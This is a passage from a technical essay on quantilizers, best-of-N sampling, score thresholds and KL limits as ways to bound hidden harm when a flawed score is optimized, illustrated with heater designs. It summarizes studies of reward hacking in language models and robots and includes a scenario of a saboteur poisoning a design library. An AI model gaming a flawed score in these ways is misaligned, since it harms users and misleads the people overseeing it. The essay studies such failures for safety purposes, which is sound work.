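Selecting a smaller top fraction q of designs raises the bound on expected harm much faster than it raises the average score if scores are normally distributed, which is plausible when each score is the sum of many small contributions. The average score of the selected designs is then φ(t)/q standard deviations above the mean, where t is the threshold in standard deviations from the mean and φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t.

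| q | Average score of selected designs | Harm multiple | Base harm at which this q is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 | 0.0034 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 | 0.00028 |

Scores and base harm are in standard deviations of the score. Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 raises the average score by 1.76, reducing it to 0.01 adds another 0.91, and reducing it to 0.001 adds another 0.70. Each of these reductions raises the bound on harm tenfold.

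The last column comes from maximizing the guarantee, which is the expected score minus h/q. The guarantee is highest when

(average selected score) − (threshold score) = h/q.

As q falls, the average score of the top fraction q gets closer to the score needed to enter it, while h/q grows, so stricter selection eventually lowers the guarantee. Suppose a standard deviation of score is worth £5 per heater and base harm costs £0.20 per heater, or 0.04 standard deviations. The best q is then slightly below 0.1. The guarantee is £6.77 above the base average score at q = 0.1, but £6.67 below it at q = 0.01, which is worse than copying an existing heater.

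The calculation is sensitive to the shape of the upper tail. There is less to gain near a physical limit. An electric heater, for instance, already turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so selecting hard on efficiency would bring almost no improvement, while the harm multiple would grow as usual. A small q looks more attractive if a few designs score far better than the rest, but those scores most need checking because they may come from errors in the simulation.

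### When high scores come only with harm

Whether any value of q works depends on how score is related to hidden harm. The invented heaters are a favourable case because a middle group, between the ordinary designs and the dangerous extreme ones, scores better than the ordinary designs and is still fairly safe. A q of 0.1 selects mostly that group. A much larger q selects mostly ordinary heaters, and a much smaller q selects mostly extreme ones.

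In the unfavourable case, the 9.9% of good heaters are ordinary ones instead, so the only way to beat an ordinary heater is to remove its safety parts. The base harm rate is still about 0.2%, and a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is still 1.1%. But its average score is only £20.20, compared with £20.02 for a draw from γ. At £100 per hazard, the quantilizer gains £0.18 in score and adds £0.90 in harm. A smaller q makes this worse. The bound still holds, but the score is a bad one, and selecting by it more carefully will not produce a better heater.

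*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a related tension in defences that keep a learning program close to a trusted reference, where the restriction that suppresses gaming can also prevent real improvement. In one of the paper's test games, diamonds earn a point and rocks lose one, but a switch makes each rock register as ten points. The highest recorded totals therefore come from collecting rocks, and a player who only gets better at finding diamonds records a lower total.

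Opryshko and colleagues' own method uses extra information, a starting set of examples that contain no gaming. The program learns from these to estimate how good a policy is, and rejects new experience that would lead it towards policies it rates as worse. They report that in all seven test tasks it performed about as well as a program trained on the true reward. In the four grid games, however, the starting examples came from versions with the opportunity for gaming removed, so somebody had to know what to remove. An engineer who knew as much about heaters could add the missing requirement to the score.

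An easier precaution is to cap the score at a level people already know how to reach safely. If the heater score is capped at £30, good and extreme heaters tie, and the quantilizer divides its probability among them in proportion to γ. Its expected harm is then 1.1% for every q of 0.1 or less. Without the cap, lowering q far enough would raise the expected harm to 100%. The cap protects the engineer from setting q too low, but gives up any improvement beyond £30. It doesn't help in the unfavourable case, where nobody knows a safe way to reach the cap.

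### Setting q from a tolerated level of harm

Hidden benefits and separate choices both raise the minimum q above h/r, where r is the highest expected harm that the engineer will accept. If designs can have hidden benefits of up to b, rearranging Carey's bound gives

q ≥ (k + b)/(r + b).

With k = 0.002 and r = 5%, the minimum q is 0.04 if there are no hidden benefits and 0.2 if b = 0.01. If the program chooses n independent parts separately and their harms may interact, q for each part must be at least the nth root of h/r. With three parts, a minimum of 0.04 for the whole heater becomes about 0.34 for each part.

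These minimums are only as accurate as the estimate of h. If the true rate could be three times the estimate, q has to be three times as large to keep the same limit. Choosing the best threshold in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* likewise requires an estimate of the share of states with corrupt rewards. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, that threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share, or 0.9 if the share is 1%.

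Sometimes no value of q is large enough. A manufacturer that will accept an expected 5 hazardous heaters in a run of 100,000 has r = 0.005%. With h at 0.2%, the formula requires a q of at least 40, but q cannot exceed 1. Existing heaters are hazardous 40 times as often as that manufacturer will accept, so it needs a safer base distribution before selection by score is worth considering.

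## Best-of-N, score thresholds and divergence penalties compared

To run a quantilizer exactly, an engineer has to know the score that marks off the top fraction q of γ, and someone who can only draw designs from γ doesn't know it. The usual workaround is *best-of-N*, which draws N designs from γ and keeps the one with the highest score. It is most familiar from language models, where the designs are answers and a scoring model rates them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calls it "the default recipe" for improving a model's output without retraining it. Other programs accept only designs above a chosen score, or limit how far the selection may move from γ on average. Only some of these rules keep the harm bound, though they can look similar.

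### The harm multiple of best-of-N

Best-of-N always returns one of the N designs it drew. Because no design has negative harm, the harm of the one it keeps is at most the total harm of all N. Each draw has an expected harm of h, so the total has an expected harm of Nh, and

expected hidden harm of best-of-N ≤ N × h.

Best-of-10 therefore has the same harm multiple as a 0.1-quantilizer. This also follows from the density ratio, because best-of-N can pick a design x only if x is among the N draws, which has probability at most Nγ(x).

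If no designs tie, the exact ratio is easy to find. Let u be the share of γ that scores below x. For x to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the one that produced x. The density ratio at x is therefore

N × u^(N−1).

Best-of-N makes a design N times as likely as under γ only at the very top of the ranking. With N = 10, a design at the 90th percentile is about 3.9 times as likely as under γ, and a median design is about a fiftieth as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every design above the 90th percentile exactly 10 times as likely and never picks one below it. *Whether or Where?* uses the same formula to show that at N = 64, about half of selections come from above the 99th percentile.

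Best-of-N makes poor use of its cap on expected harm. For N = 10, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten draws is in the top tenth, so the rule returns a design from outside it. An engineer can do better at the same multiple by drawing more designs and picking one at random from the best k of N. Each of the best k has a 1/k chance of selection, so the expected harm is at most Nh/k. For example, drawing 1,000 heaters and picking at random from the best 100 has a multiple of 10, the same as best-of-10. The rules compare as follows in the heater example.

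| Rule | Chance of a good heater | Chance of an extreme heater | Expected hidden harm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 64% | 1.0% | 1.09% | £26.61 |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 100 | 87% | 1.0% | 1.10% | £28.91 |
| Random pick from the best 100 of 1,000 | 95% | 1.0% | 1.10% | £29.72 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 99% | 1.0% | 1.10% | £30.10 |

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose this rule for language models. They state that it differs from the exact quantilizer by at most 1/N in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. That bound seems too strong, because with 1,000 draws in the heater example, the two rules' chances of picking an ordinary heater differ by nearly 4 percentage points. The 1/N figure holds for the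 average rank of the selected design, and the cap on harm holds exactly for any number of draws.

### What happens as N grows

As computing gets cheaper, it is always tempting to raise N. Suppose, as before, that each hazardous heater costs £100, and that a heater's true value is its score minus any such cost. The average true value under best-of-N is £20.81 at N = 1, where the rule copies existing heaters. It rises to about £26.97 at N = 24 and then falls. From N = 107 onwards, best-of-N is worse than copying, although its average score is still rising.

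In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that the expected true value changes direction at most once as N increases. Besides rising and then falling, it can therefore only rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Whether or Where?* models the score as a bounded true value plus an error. In this model, the upper tail of the error determines whether a decline is possible, and the correlation between score and true value determines where it begins. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly uses extreme value theory to distinguish steady improvement from decline.

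Khalaf and colleagues also provide a procedure, HedgeTune, that finds the best N from a sample of outputs with known scores and true values. For a language model, a slower and better scoring model can sometimes supply the true values. Nobody can supply them for hidden harm, so the engineer has to set N from h and the tolerated level of harm, as with q. Picking at random from the best k outputs avoids part of this difficulty, because if N and k grow in proportion, extra computing brings the rule closer to an exact quantilizer without changing the cap.

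### Other ways to choose among N draws

The proof that expected harm is at most Nh does not depend on the score, so the bound holds for any rule that returns one of N draws from γ, even if the score is nonsense or the person choosing wants to do harm. It therefore covers several variants of best-of-N that researchers developed to keep a flawed score from fully determining the choice.

*Soft best-of-N* picks one of the N draws, each with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the draw's score. With λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Its harm multiple is at most N for every λ. If scores span a range R, the multiple is also at most e^(λR), which is a tighter limit than N when λ is small.

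*Best-of-Poisson*, from Khalaf and colleagues, sets the number of draws to one plus a Poisson-distributed random number with mean μ. Its density ratio is highest for the top-scoring design, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws.

A pessimistic rule lowers the scores of unusual candidates before it picks the best. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual ones, and the rule subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. According to Carey, a similar rule that combines score with resemblance to human designs has no harm bound. But Carey's rule searches every possible design, while Yu and colleagues choose among N draws from the base distribution, so their expected harm is at most N times that of a single draw, even if the network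 fails to detect any unusual answers.

Many programs also filter designs for safety before selecting one. If the program draws N designs and discards those that fail, the multiple is still N. If it keeps drawing until N designs have passed, and a fraction a of γ passes, the multiple relative to γ can be N/a. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines filters that sometimes pass unsafe outputs. If the unsafe outputs that pass have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe ones, the probability that best-of-N picks an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake. At a fixed N, the cap still limits the risk. If unsafe designs make up 0.01% of those that pass, best-of-10 picks one at most 0.1% of the time.

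All of this requires each of the N candidates to be drawn from γ. If an evolutionary program breeds its hundredth candidate from the best of the first ninety-nine, its harm multiple isn't 100, even though it has evaluated 100 designs.

### Conditioning on a score threshold

Another natural approach is to fix a minimum score t and draw from γ until a design reaches it. The result has the distribution of γ *conditioned* on a score of at least t:

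γ(x) / P(score ≥ t), for designs that reach t, and 0 for the rest.

Drawing from γ until a design scores at least t is exactly a q-quantilizer with q = P(score ≥ t). If the engineer sets t at a quantile of γ, such as the 90th percentile, the harm multiple is known in advance. If t is a performance target, the multiple depends on how rarely designs drawn from γ meet it. For the heaters, a target of £30 gives a multiple of 10 and a target of £40 gives 1,000. No heater in γ reaches £41, so a program with that target would draw forever.

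On average the program needs 1/q draws to find a design that passes, and 1/q is also the harm multiple. Slow sampling is therefore a useful warning. If it takes about a million draws to meet the target, the chosen design may be a million times as likely as it was under γ. Replacing the sampling with a faster search removes this warning without reducing the danger.

Sriraman and Block reach the same rule from a different direction. They start with a reference language model, which plays the part of γ, and a learned score between 0 and R_max. For a chosen number M, they measure how much probability a selection rule S places above the cap of M times the reference:

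excess = Σ max(S(x) − Mγ(x), 0).

They then look for the rule that maximizes its expected score minus R_max times the excess. They prove in Lemma 1 that the best rule is the reference model conditioned on a score in the top 1/M, which is a 1/M-quantilizer. Moving a unit of probability to a better answer raises the expected score by at most R_max, and placing it above the cap adds a penalty of R_max, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. Within the cap, the rule maximizes expected score by giving the best answers as much probability as the cap allows before moving to worse ones, as in the optimality argument for quantilizers.

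The best rule depends on the size of the penalty. In the heater example with M = 10, moving probability from a good heater to an extreme one gains £10 per unit, so with a penalty of only £9 per unit of excess, the best rule would build an extreme heater every time. Sriraman and Block note only that the solution can become more complicated when the penalty weight is below R_max.

The paper doesn't cite Taylor's work, so this was probably an independent discovery. If so, it was not the first, since Carey identifies another in a 2017 method for planning with a learned model of the world.

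The guarantee that Sriraman and Block prove concerns ranking mistakes. Let ε measure how often the learned score and the true reward disagree about which of two reference answers is better. Up to a constant factor, the loss of the threshold rule against a chosen comparison model is at most the sum of

- Mε, the cost of ranking mistakes
- the comparison model's own excess over the cap M, which is the price of not being allowed to copy it
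- 1/N, for using N draws in place of the exact threshold.

The term Mε is Taylor's bound with ranking mistakes in place of harm. For ordinary best-of-N, the corresponding term grows with N. The loss is in *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model. Win rate suits language models whose users compare answers in pairs, but it fits engineering harm badly, because a heater that burns down a house loses one comparison, just as a slightly too noisy heater does. Sriraman and Block also prove that, by this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They expect it to remain the dominant method where people don't need performance to keep improving with N. Their paper has no experiments.

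### How conditional design methods depart from quantilization

Protein designers used threshold conditioning before the current interest in best-of-N. In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) wanted proteins with some property, such as bright fluorescence, and used a predictive model of that property, which they call an oracle. Oracles are often badly wrong far from their training data, so a search that simply maximizes the prediction tends to produce unrealistic proteins. To avoid this, they aim to sample from a base distribution of known proteins, conditioned on the property being at least as high as a target. Doing this exactly would be quantilization, but the working method differs in several ways.

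Its threshold is soft. The oracle gives each protein x a probability P(S|x) of meeting the target, and the conditional distribution weights x by that probability:

γ(x) P(S|x) / P(S),

where P(S) is the average chance of meeting the target under γ. This change is harmless to the bound. P(S|x) is at most 1, so the density ratio is at most 1/P(S), and P(S) simply takes the place of q.

A more serious change is that nobody chooses q. The target is usually so rare that direct sampling would almost never reach it. Brookes and colleagues note that the design problem would otherwise be easy. The program therefore begins with a modest threshold and raises it each round to a set percentile of the predictions in its latest sample. By the end, P(S) may be so small that the harm multiple is enormous.

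The program also can't draw from the conditional distribution directly, so it fits a second generative model to weighted samples, by default 100 per round. The fitted model may give some probability to proteins that are far rarer, or impossible, under γ. The fitting procedure does little to prevent this, because it penalizes the model heavily for missing part of the target distribution and only lightly for putting probability outside it. This step therefore removes any cap on the density ratio. A separate problem is that the base distribution is itself a generative model learned from examples.

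One feature does pull the program back towards γ. Brookes and colleagues multiply each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under γ to its probability under the current model, so a protein that the search has made too common counts for less in the next round. The program's forerunner, *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), lacks this correction and fits each round's model to the best samples from the previous round's model. That would give the same answer as conditioning γ once on the final threshold if the thresholds were hard and the fits perfect, but when the fits are imperfect, the errors accumulate.

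They tested the method on simulated protein fluorescence, using a statistical model fitted to real measurements to supply the "true" brightness of any sequence. They trained both the base distribution and the oracle, which predicts brightness, on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data. This guaranteed that the oracle would be unreliable for bright proteins. Each of eight methods had a budget of 10,000 sequences or update steps. The three methods that ignored the base distribution and optimized only the prediction produced sequences with high predicted brightness but poor true brightness. Conditioning on the base distribution gave the brightest proteins with each of three kinds of oracle.

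This is good evidence that staying near a base distribution protects against errors in the score. We can learn little from it about hidden harm, because the test measured only brightness, the property the score was meant to predict. The base was a set of dim proteins, and their safety was not considered.

### Limits on KL divergence

The most common way to keep a program near a reference distribution is to limit or penalize its *KL divergence*. For a selection rule S this is

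KL = Σ S(x) log(S(x)/γ(x)),

the average logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over what the rule selects. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 0.1-quantilizer makes everything it selects 10 times as likely (leaving ties aside), so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

A cap on the density ratio limits the KL divergence, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose 0.2% of the designs in γ are hazardous. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a hazardous one at most 2% of the time. Now consider a rule that picks a hazardous design with probability a and otherwise draws from the safe ones, in both cases in proportion to γ. Its KL divergence is

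a log(a/0.002) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/0.998),

which equals 2.3 nats when a is about 48%. The rule makes hazardous designs about 240 times as likely as under γ, but they are only half of what it selects, and the other half brings the average down.

Under a KL limit, making the base distribution safer does little to reduce the risk. If a hazard has a probability of one in a million under γ, a rule with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats can still pick it about 20% of the time. The upper limit on the probability of picking the hazard falls roughly with the logarithm of the hazard's rarity, while the quantilizer's limit falls in direct proportion to the hazard's probability under γ. If a single design can do unlimited harm, a KL limit doesn't cap expected harm at any multiple of h, the expected harm under γ, because an adversary can always make the hazard rarer and more destructive while keeping h the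 same.

The *chi-squared divergence* is a stricter average, the mean under γ of (density ratio − 1)². *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* shows that limiting this divergence bounds the chance of an unsafe selection, however large N is. The table compares the three kinds of limit, each set so that a 0.1-quantilizer just meets it.

| Limit | Highest chance of a hazard with base rate 0.2% | Highest chance of a hazard with base rate one in a million |
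|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 2% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 14% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 nats | 48% | 20% |

These are worst cases, since a real program is built to raise the score, not to find hazards. For a given KL divergence, the highest expected score comes from the *tilted* distribution, which multiplies γ(x) by e^(λs(x)) and rescales the results to sum to one. With the heater scores of £20, £30 and £40, the tilted rule with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats picks an extreme heater 26% of the time, against 1% for the 0.1-quantilizer. This raises the average score by £1.20, from £30.10 to £31.30, and the expected harm from 1.1% to about 26%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* cites a 2024 argument that language models have the same weakness when errors in the score have a heavy tail, because those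 errors dominate among the highest scores and a KL penalty can't remove them.

The tilted rule does much less damage if it uses each design's percentile rank instead of its raw score, because a rank can't exceed 100%. At 2.3 nats, its density ratio is then at most about 27, compared with 260 for extreme heaters under the raw scores. Best-of-N also depends only on ranks and behaves nearly the same way. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes best-of-N and its soft version as practical approximations to tilting that need only draws and scores. When scores are evenly spread, Khalaf and colleagues find that best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted rule with the same average score.

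The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses to compare ways of gaming a score. For N = 10 the bound is 1.4 nats, while a 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same harm multiple of 10, has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. Best-of-26 has about the same KL divergence as the 0.1-quantilizer, but its harm multiple is 26. An engineer who wants to limit hidden harm should therefore record N, or the highest density ratio, rather than rely on the KL divergence.

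### Tests on games and language models

Researchers have mostly tested selection rules for the quality of what they select, and much less for harm. In Carey's three control games, quantilizers always beat the maximizer, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01.

Carey's quantilizers were neural networks, each trained on only the top fraction q of the recorded games. At q = 0.01, the Hopper network had about 38 recordings and the pinball network about four. Carey's description of the method mentions only values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the score rose as q fell, as it should. In pinball, the one game where the harm bound applied, the score showed no clear trend, so those networks can't have been close to exact quantilizers. The base was ordinary human play, which nobody had checked for safety.

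Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-N, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson on Pythia, a small open language model. In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. True reward rose and then fell as N increased. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

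They then trained small scoring models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for the truth, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of these scores led to the same rise and fall, and tuning λ or N avoided the fall. Where a score was at odds with the truth throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score and draws from the base model. The larger model estimated what people prefer, so the test didn't measure harm, and the base model had not been trained to be safe.

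Yu and colleagues tested values of N up to 512 on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and a set of mixed reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard), with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with pessimism | Pessimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
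| MATH-500 | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

Pessimism clearly reduced the decline. On the two harder sets, the program did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the score, which suggests that the score was making its choices worse there. Yu and colleagues trained the pessimism network only on GSM8K, so its benefit on the other sets is encouraging for engineers who can't anticipate every kind of product. But the test shows only that pessimism catches the kind of oddness that goes with wrong answers, and a heater without an overheat switch might look entirely typical. The harm bound would not help at N = 512 unless h were very small, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether the base model was safe.

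### Tests on robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing engineering harm. A robot-control model generated N short sequences of arm movements, and a simulator scored each for progress on the task and for safety, such as avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the scoring simulator by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then carried out the chosen movements in an accurate simulator and counted safety violations over 60 cases, running each case ten times.

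| Rule | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best-of-75, flawed scores | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-75, accurate scores | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, even flawed selection made the robot slightly safer, because the score included safety and was mostly right. In some cases, though, raising N made the robot much less safe. In the hardest human-safety tasks with an over-responsive simulated arm, violations rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. In a banana-placing task with an under-responsive arm, they rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and the banana figures rest on only ten runs at each N, so they show that raising N can increase violations but not how often it does.

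A stricter safety rule didn't solve the problem. On a subset of 40 cases with noisy object positions, Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. Unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contained more high-scoring movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. This harm is hidden from the program, since no rule that uses the same predictions can detect it.

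Soft best-of-N helped moderately. With 75 candidates and an under-responsive arm, the best setting cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The gains were similar for an over-responsive arm and smaller for noisy positions. No single λ was best in every case. Khattar and colleagues also tried recalibrating the weights on safety and progress, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. This helped in the hardest human-safety tasks but generally made both measures worse for under-responsive arms.

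The harm bound could not have protected this robot. The model chose a new movement every five steps in runs of up to 200 steps, so a run had up to 40 selections, and the factors of N from separate selections can compound. The base model was also unsafe before any selection, with a harm rate of 10.3%, so even for a single choice among complete runs, the bound Nh exceeds 100% at N = 10.

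## Which designs a record of human work represents

Every rule that has a harm bound limits harm to a multiple of its base distribution's harm, so the choice of base matters at least as much as the choice of rule. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. In engineering the natural answer is "human designs", but that could mean several distributions, some many times more dangerous than others.

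### A uniform distribution over possible designs

The simplest base that needs no human designs treats every possible design as equally likely. A random arrangement of wire, switches and sheet metal usually does nothing, so it may do little harm. But if only one arrangement in a billion can heat a room, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find a heater. Even if only one arrangement in a million is harmful, h/q is then 1,000, which is useless as a bound on the chance of harm. If the base is human designs instead, and half of them heat a room well, a q of 0.5 is small enough and the harm multiple is 2.

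"Equally likely" is also ambiguous when features vary continuously. Suppose the heating wire can be up to 2 mm thick. Half of the wires are thinner than 1 mm if all diameters are equally likely, but only a quarter are if all cross-sectional areas are equally likely. The engineer has to choose between the two, and the choice changes how many heaters have dangerously thin wire.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a more general reason for caution in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple, and a program picks the outcome with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The program picks death under two of them and survival under four, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if relabelling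 turns each setting that favours one set of outcomes into n distinct settings that favour another set, at least n times as many settings favour the second set. Their result covers decision rules including random choice, maximization and, in an appendix, quantilizers with a uniform base.

Turner and Tadepalli write about agents that keep their options open to gain power, but their counting argument also applies to designs. Suppose nine of ten possible heaters are unsafe. With a uniform base, a 0.1-quantilizer picks the top-scoring heater, which is unsafe in nine-tenths of the possible rankings. An engineer's score for heaters is probably even more likely than a random ranking to put an unsafe one first, because safety parts cost money.

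A base distribution of human designs breaks the symmetry in this argument. Suppose engineers produce the safe heater 99.1% of the time and each of the nine unsafe ones 0.1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks an unsafe heater at most 9% of the time, whatever the ranking.

Another way to build a base distribution without human designs is to give each design less weight the larger its estimated side effects. This avoids the need to model human engineers. But the base is then only as safe as the estimates are accurate, and a design gets no penalty for a hazard that nobody thought to include in them.

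### Whether a quantilizer is just a small optimizer

One objection to quantilizers is that they are equivalent to ordinary optimizers whose output is limited to a few bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ options. The argument uses a base distribution in which a design that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. It compares a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ to an optimizer that can only output designs with n-bit descriptions.

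- The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. The best design with an n-bit description has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so nothing in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the base scores worse than it does.
- The optimizer does about as well as the quantilizer. In a fixed pseudo-random list of draws from the base, a design from the top 2⁻ⁿ will usually turn up within a few times 2ⁿ entries. Its position in the list takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, so the optimizer can name it.

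The two therefore reach the same score, give or take a constant number of bits. According to the objection, if limiting an optimizer's output isn't a satisfactory safety measure, neither is quantilization.

The equivalence holds for scores but not for hidden harm. An optimizer with a fixed list picks the same design every time, so its harm multiple can be very large. If it instead gets a fresh list of 2ⁿ draws each time, it is running best-of-N with N = 2ⁿ, and its harm multiple is at most 2ⁿ, a limit that doubles with each extra bit of choice.

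The better reply is that a quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. A 0.25-quantilizer over human designs has two bits of influence, about as much as a manager who picks one of four engineers' drawings. Whether that is dangerous depends on what engineers draw. The base in the objection favors designs with short descriptions, such as a heater with no safety parts, so a few bits of influence could cause a lot of damage. If describing an overheat switch takes ten more bits, a heater with the switch is about a thousandth as likely under that base as the same heater without it.

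### What counts as one design

To turn a record into a probability distribution, someone must decide how much each entry counts. Counting each design once can give a very different harm rate from weighting designs by units sold, as the example of hazardous designs that sold poorly showed. Counting each design once is also ambiguous when a drawing library stores every revision. Suppose a library holds 100 heaters, and engineers revised one model 39 times to fix its faults. If each file counts once, that model makes up 40 of 139 files, or 29% of the base, and a 0.1-quantilizer could pick it every time. Keeping only the final revision would cut its share to 1%.

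The record may also contain designs intended to cause harm. Suppose an open library holds 10,000 heaters, and a saboteur uploads ten dangerous ones with excellent scores. They make up about 0.1% of the record, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them 1% of the time, but a 0.001-quantilizer does so almost every time. If the saboteur uploads 1,000 copies, even the 0.1-quantilizer picks one 91% of the time. The bound still holds in each case if h includes the uploads, but an engineer who measured h before the uploads would expect a much safer result.

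Weighting by units sold would defend against this attack, because nobody has bought the saboteur's heaters. Deleting suspicious entries also helps, but only if somebody can recognize them. Accidentally dangerous designs are usually harder to spot, since the people who drew them thought they were safe.

### CAD files, patents and cleared medical devices

The records that are easiest to obtain often contain little information about safety. The ABC dataset, a collection of about a million computer-aided design (CAD) models, comes from public documents on Onshape, a web-based design service. Anyone, including students and hobbyists, can create a public document there without first building the object. The files describe shapes in detail but don't show whether a part ever went into a product or whether it broke, so a base distribution made from them represents drafts more than finished products.

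Patent archives cover far more kinds of product, but they contain few of the routine designs that engineers reuse because they work. This is because an invention must be new, useful and non-obvious to get a United States patent. The inventor generally doesn't have to build it, and the examiner doesn't test whether it is safe to use. The patent office also publishes most applications after 18 months, including many that it later rejects. A patent claim usually covers a whole family of designs, so to sample a single heater from the archive, somebody has to fill in dimensions and materials that the inventor left open. Those choices can determine whether the heater is safe.

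Lists of permitted products offer better evidence of safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a database of medical devices cleared through its 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Clearance rules out many bad drafts. But it compares each device with an earlier one, so a series of small changes can produce a device very different from the original, much as repeated quantilization can. A later recall doesn't remove the clearance from the database, so an engineer would have to check the database against recall records. The published summaries also leave out most of what a factory would need to make the device.

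Complete drawings generally seem easy to collect only when nobody has checked them, because designs that have passed serious checks tend to be trade secrets. A manufacturer's own archive of released products could contain complete drawings of checked designs, but only for the kinds of product it already makes.

### Drafts and shipped designs

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 heater drafts are hazardous, and testing catches 95% of those and passes every safe draft. Two hazardous drafts get through along with 960 safe ones, so about 0.2% of shipped designs are hazardous. Suppose complaints and recalls later remove three-quarters of those hazardous designs, and the safe ones all stay on sale.

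| Record | Hazardous | Bound at q = 0.1 | Bound at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 4% | 40% | 400% |
| Shipped designs | 0.21% | 2.1% | 21% |
| Designs still on sale after recalls | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

People might reasonably call any of these three records "human designs", but the bound for drafts is nearly 80 times the bound for designs that survived recalls. An engineer who trains a model on drafts and takes h from accident reports about products on sale would be wrong by the same factor.

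Companies don't decide which designs to ship on safety alone. If hazardous heaters are cheaper to make, managers may favour them. Suppose the company ships both of the hazardous drafts that pass the tests but only half of the safe ones. Then 2 of 482 shipped designs are hazardous, and the bound at q = 0.1 doubles to 4.1%. Recalls remove only the hazards that people notice in time. Manufacturers once used asbestos as insulation in household appliances, and the diseases it causes take decades to appear.

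One clear advantage of drafts is that an engineer can test them after selection. In the worst case, all 40 hazardous drafts are among the 100 that score best, so it would be reckless to build a 0.1-quantilizer's pick from those 100 untested. If the engineer instead applies the usual tests to each draw until one passes, the final design comes from a pool of 62, of which 2 are hazardous. The risk is then at most 3.2%, compared with 2.1% if the tests come first, and the engineer needs fewer than two tests on average instead of 1,000. So when a company has many untested drafts and a good test, selecting first and testing afterwards is nearly as safe and far cheaper.

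### A brief with few precedents

So far the base has been a distribution over heaters, but records usually cover designs for many purposes. If the record includes industrial furnaces, a search for heat per unit cost may well return one. That furnace might be safe in a steelworks but would be dangerous in a bedroom, so the harm c(x) depends on what the design is for as well as on the design itself.

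The obvious remedy is to condition on the *brief*, the statement of what the product has to do. In probability terms, this means

γ(x | brief) = γ(x and brief) / γ(brief),

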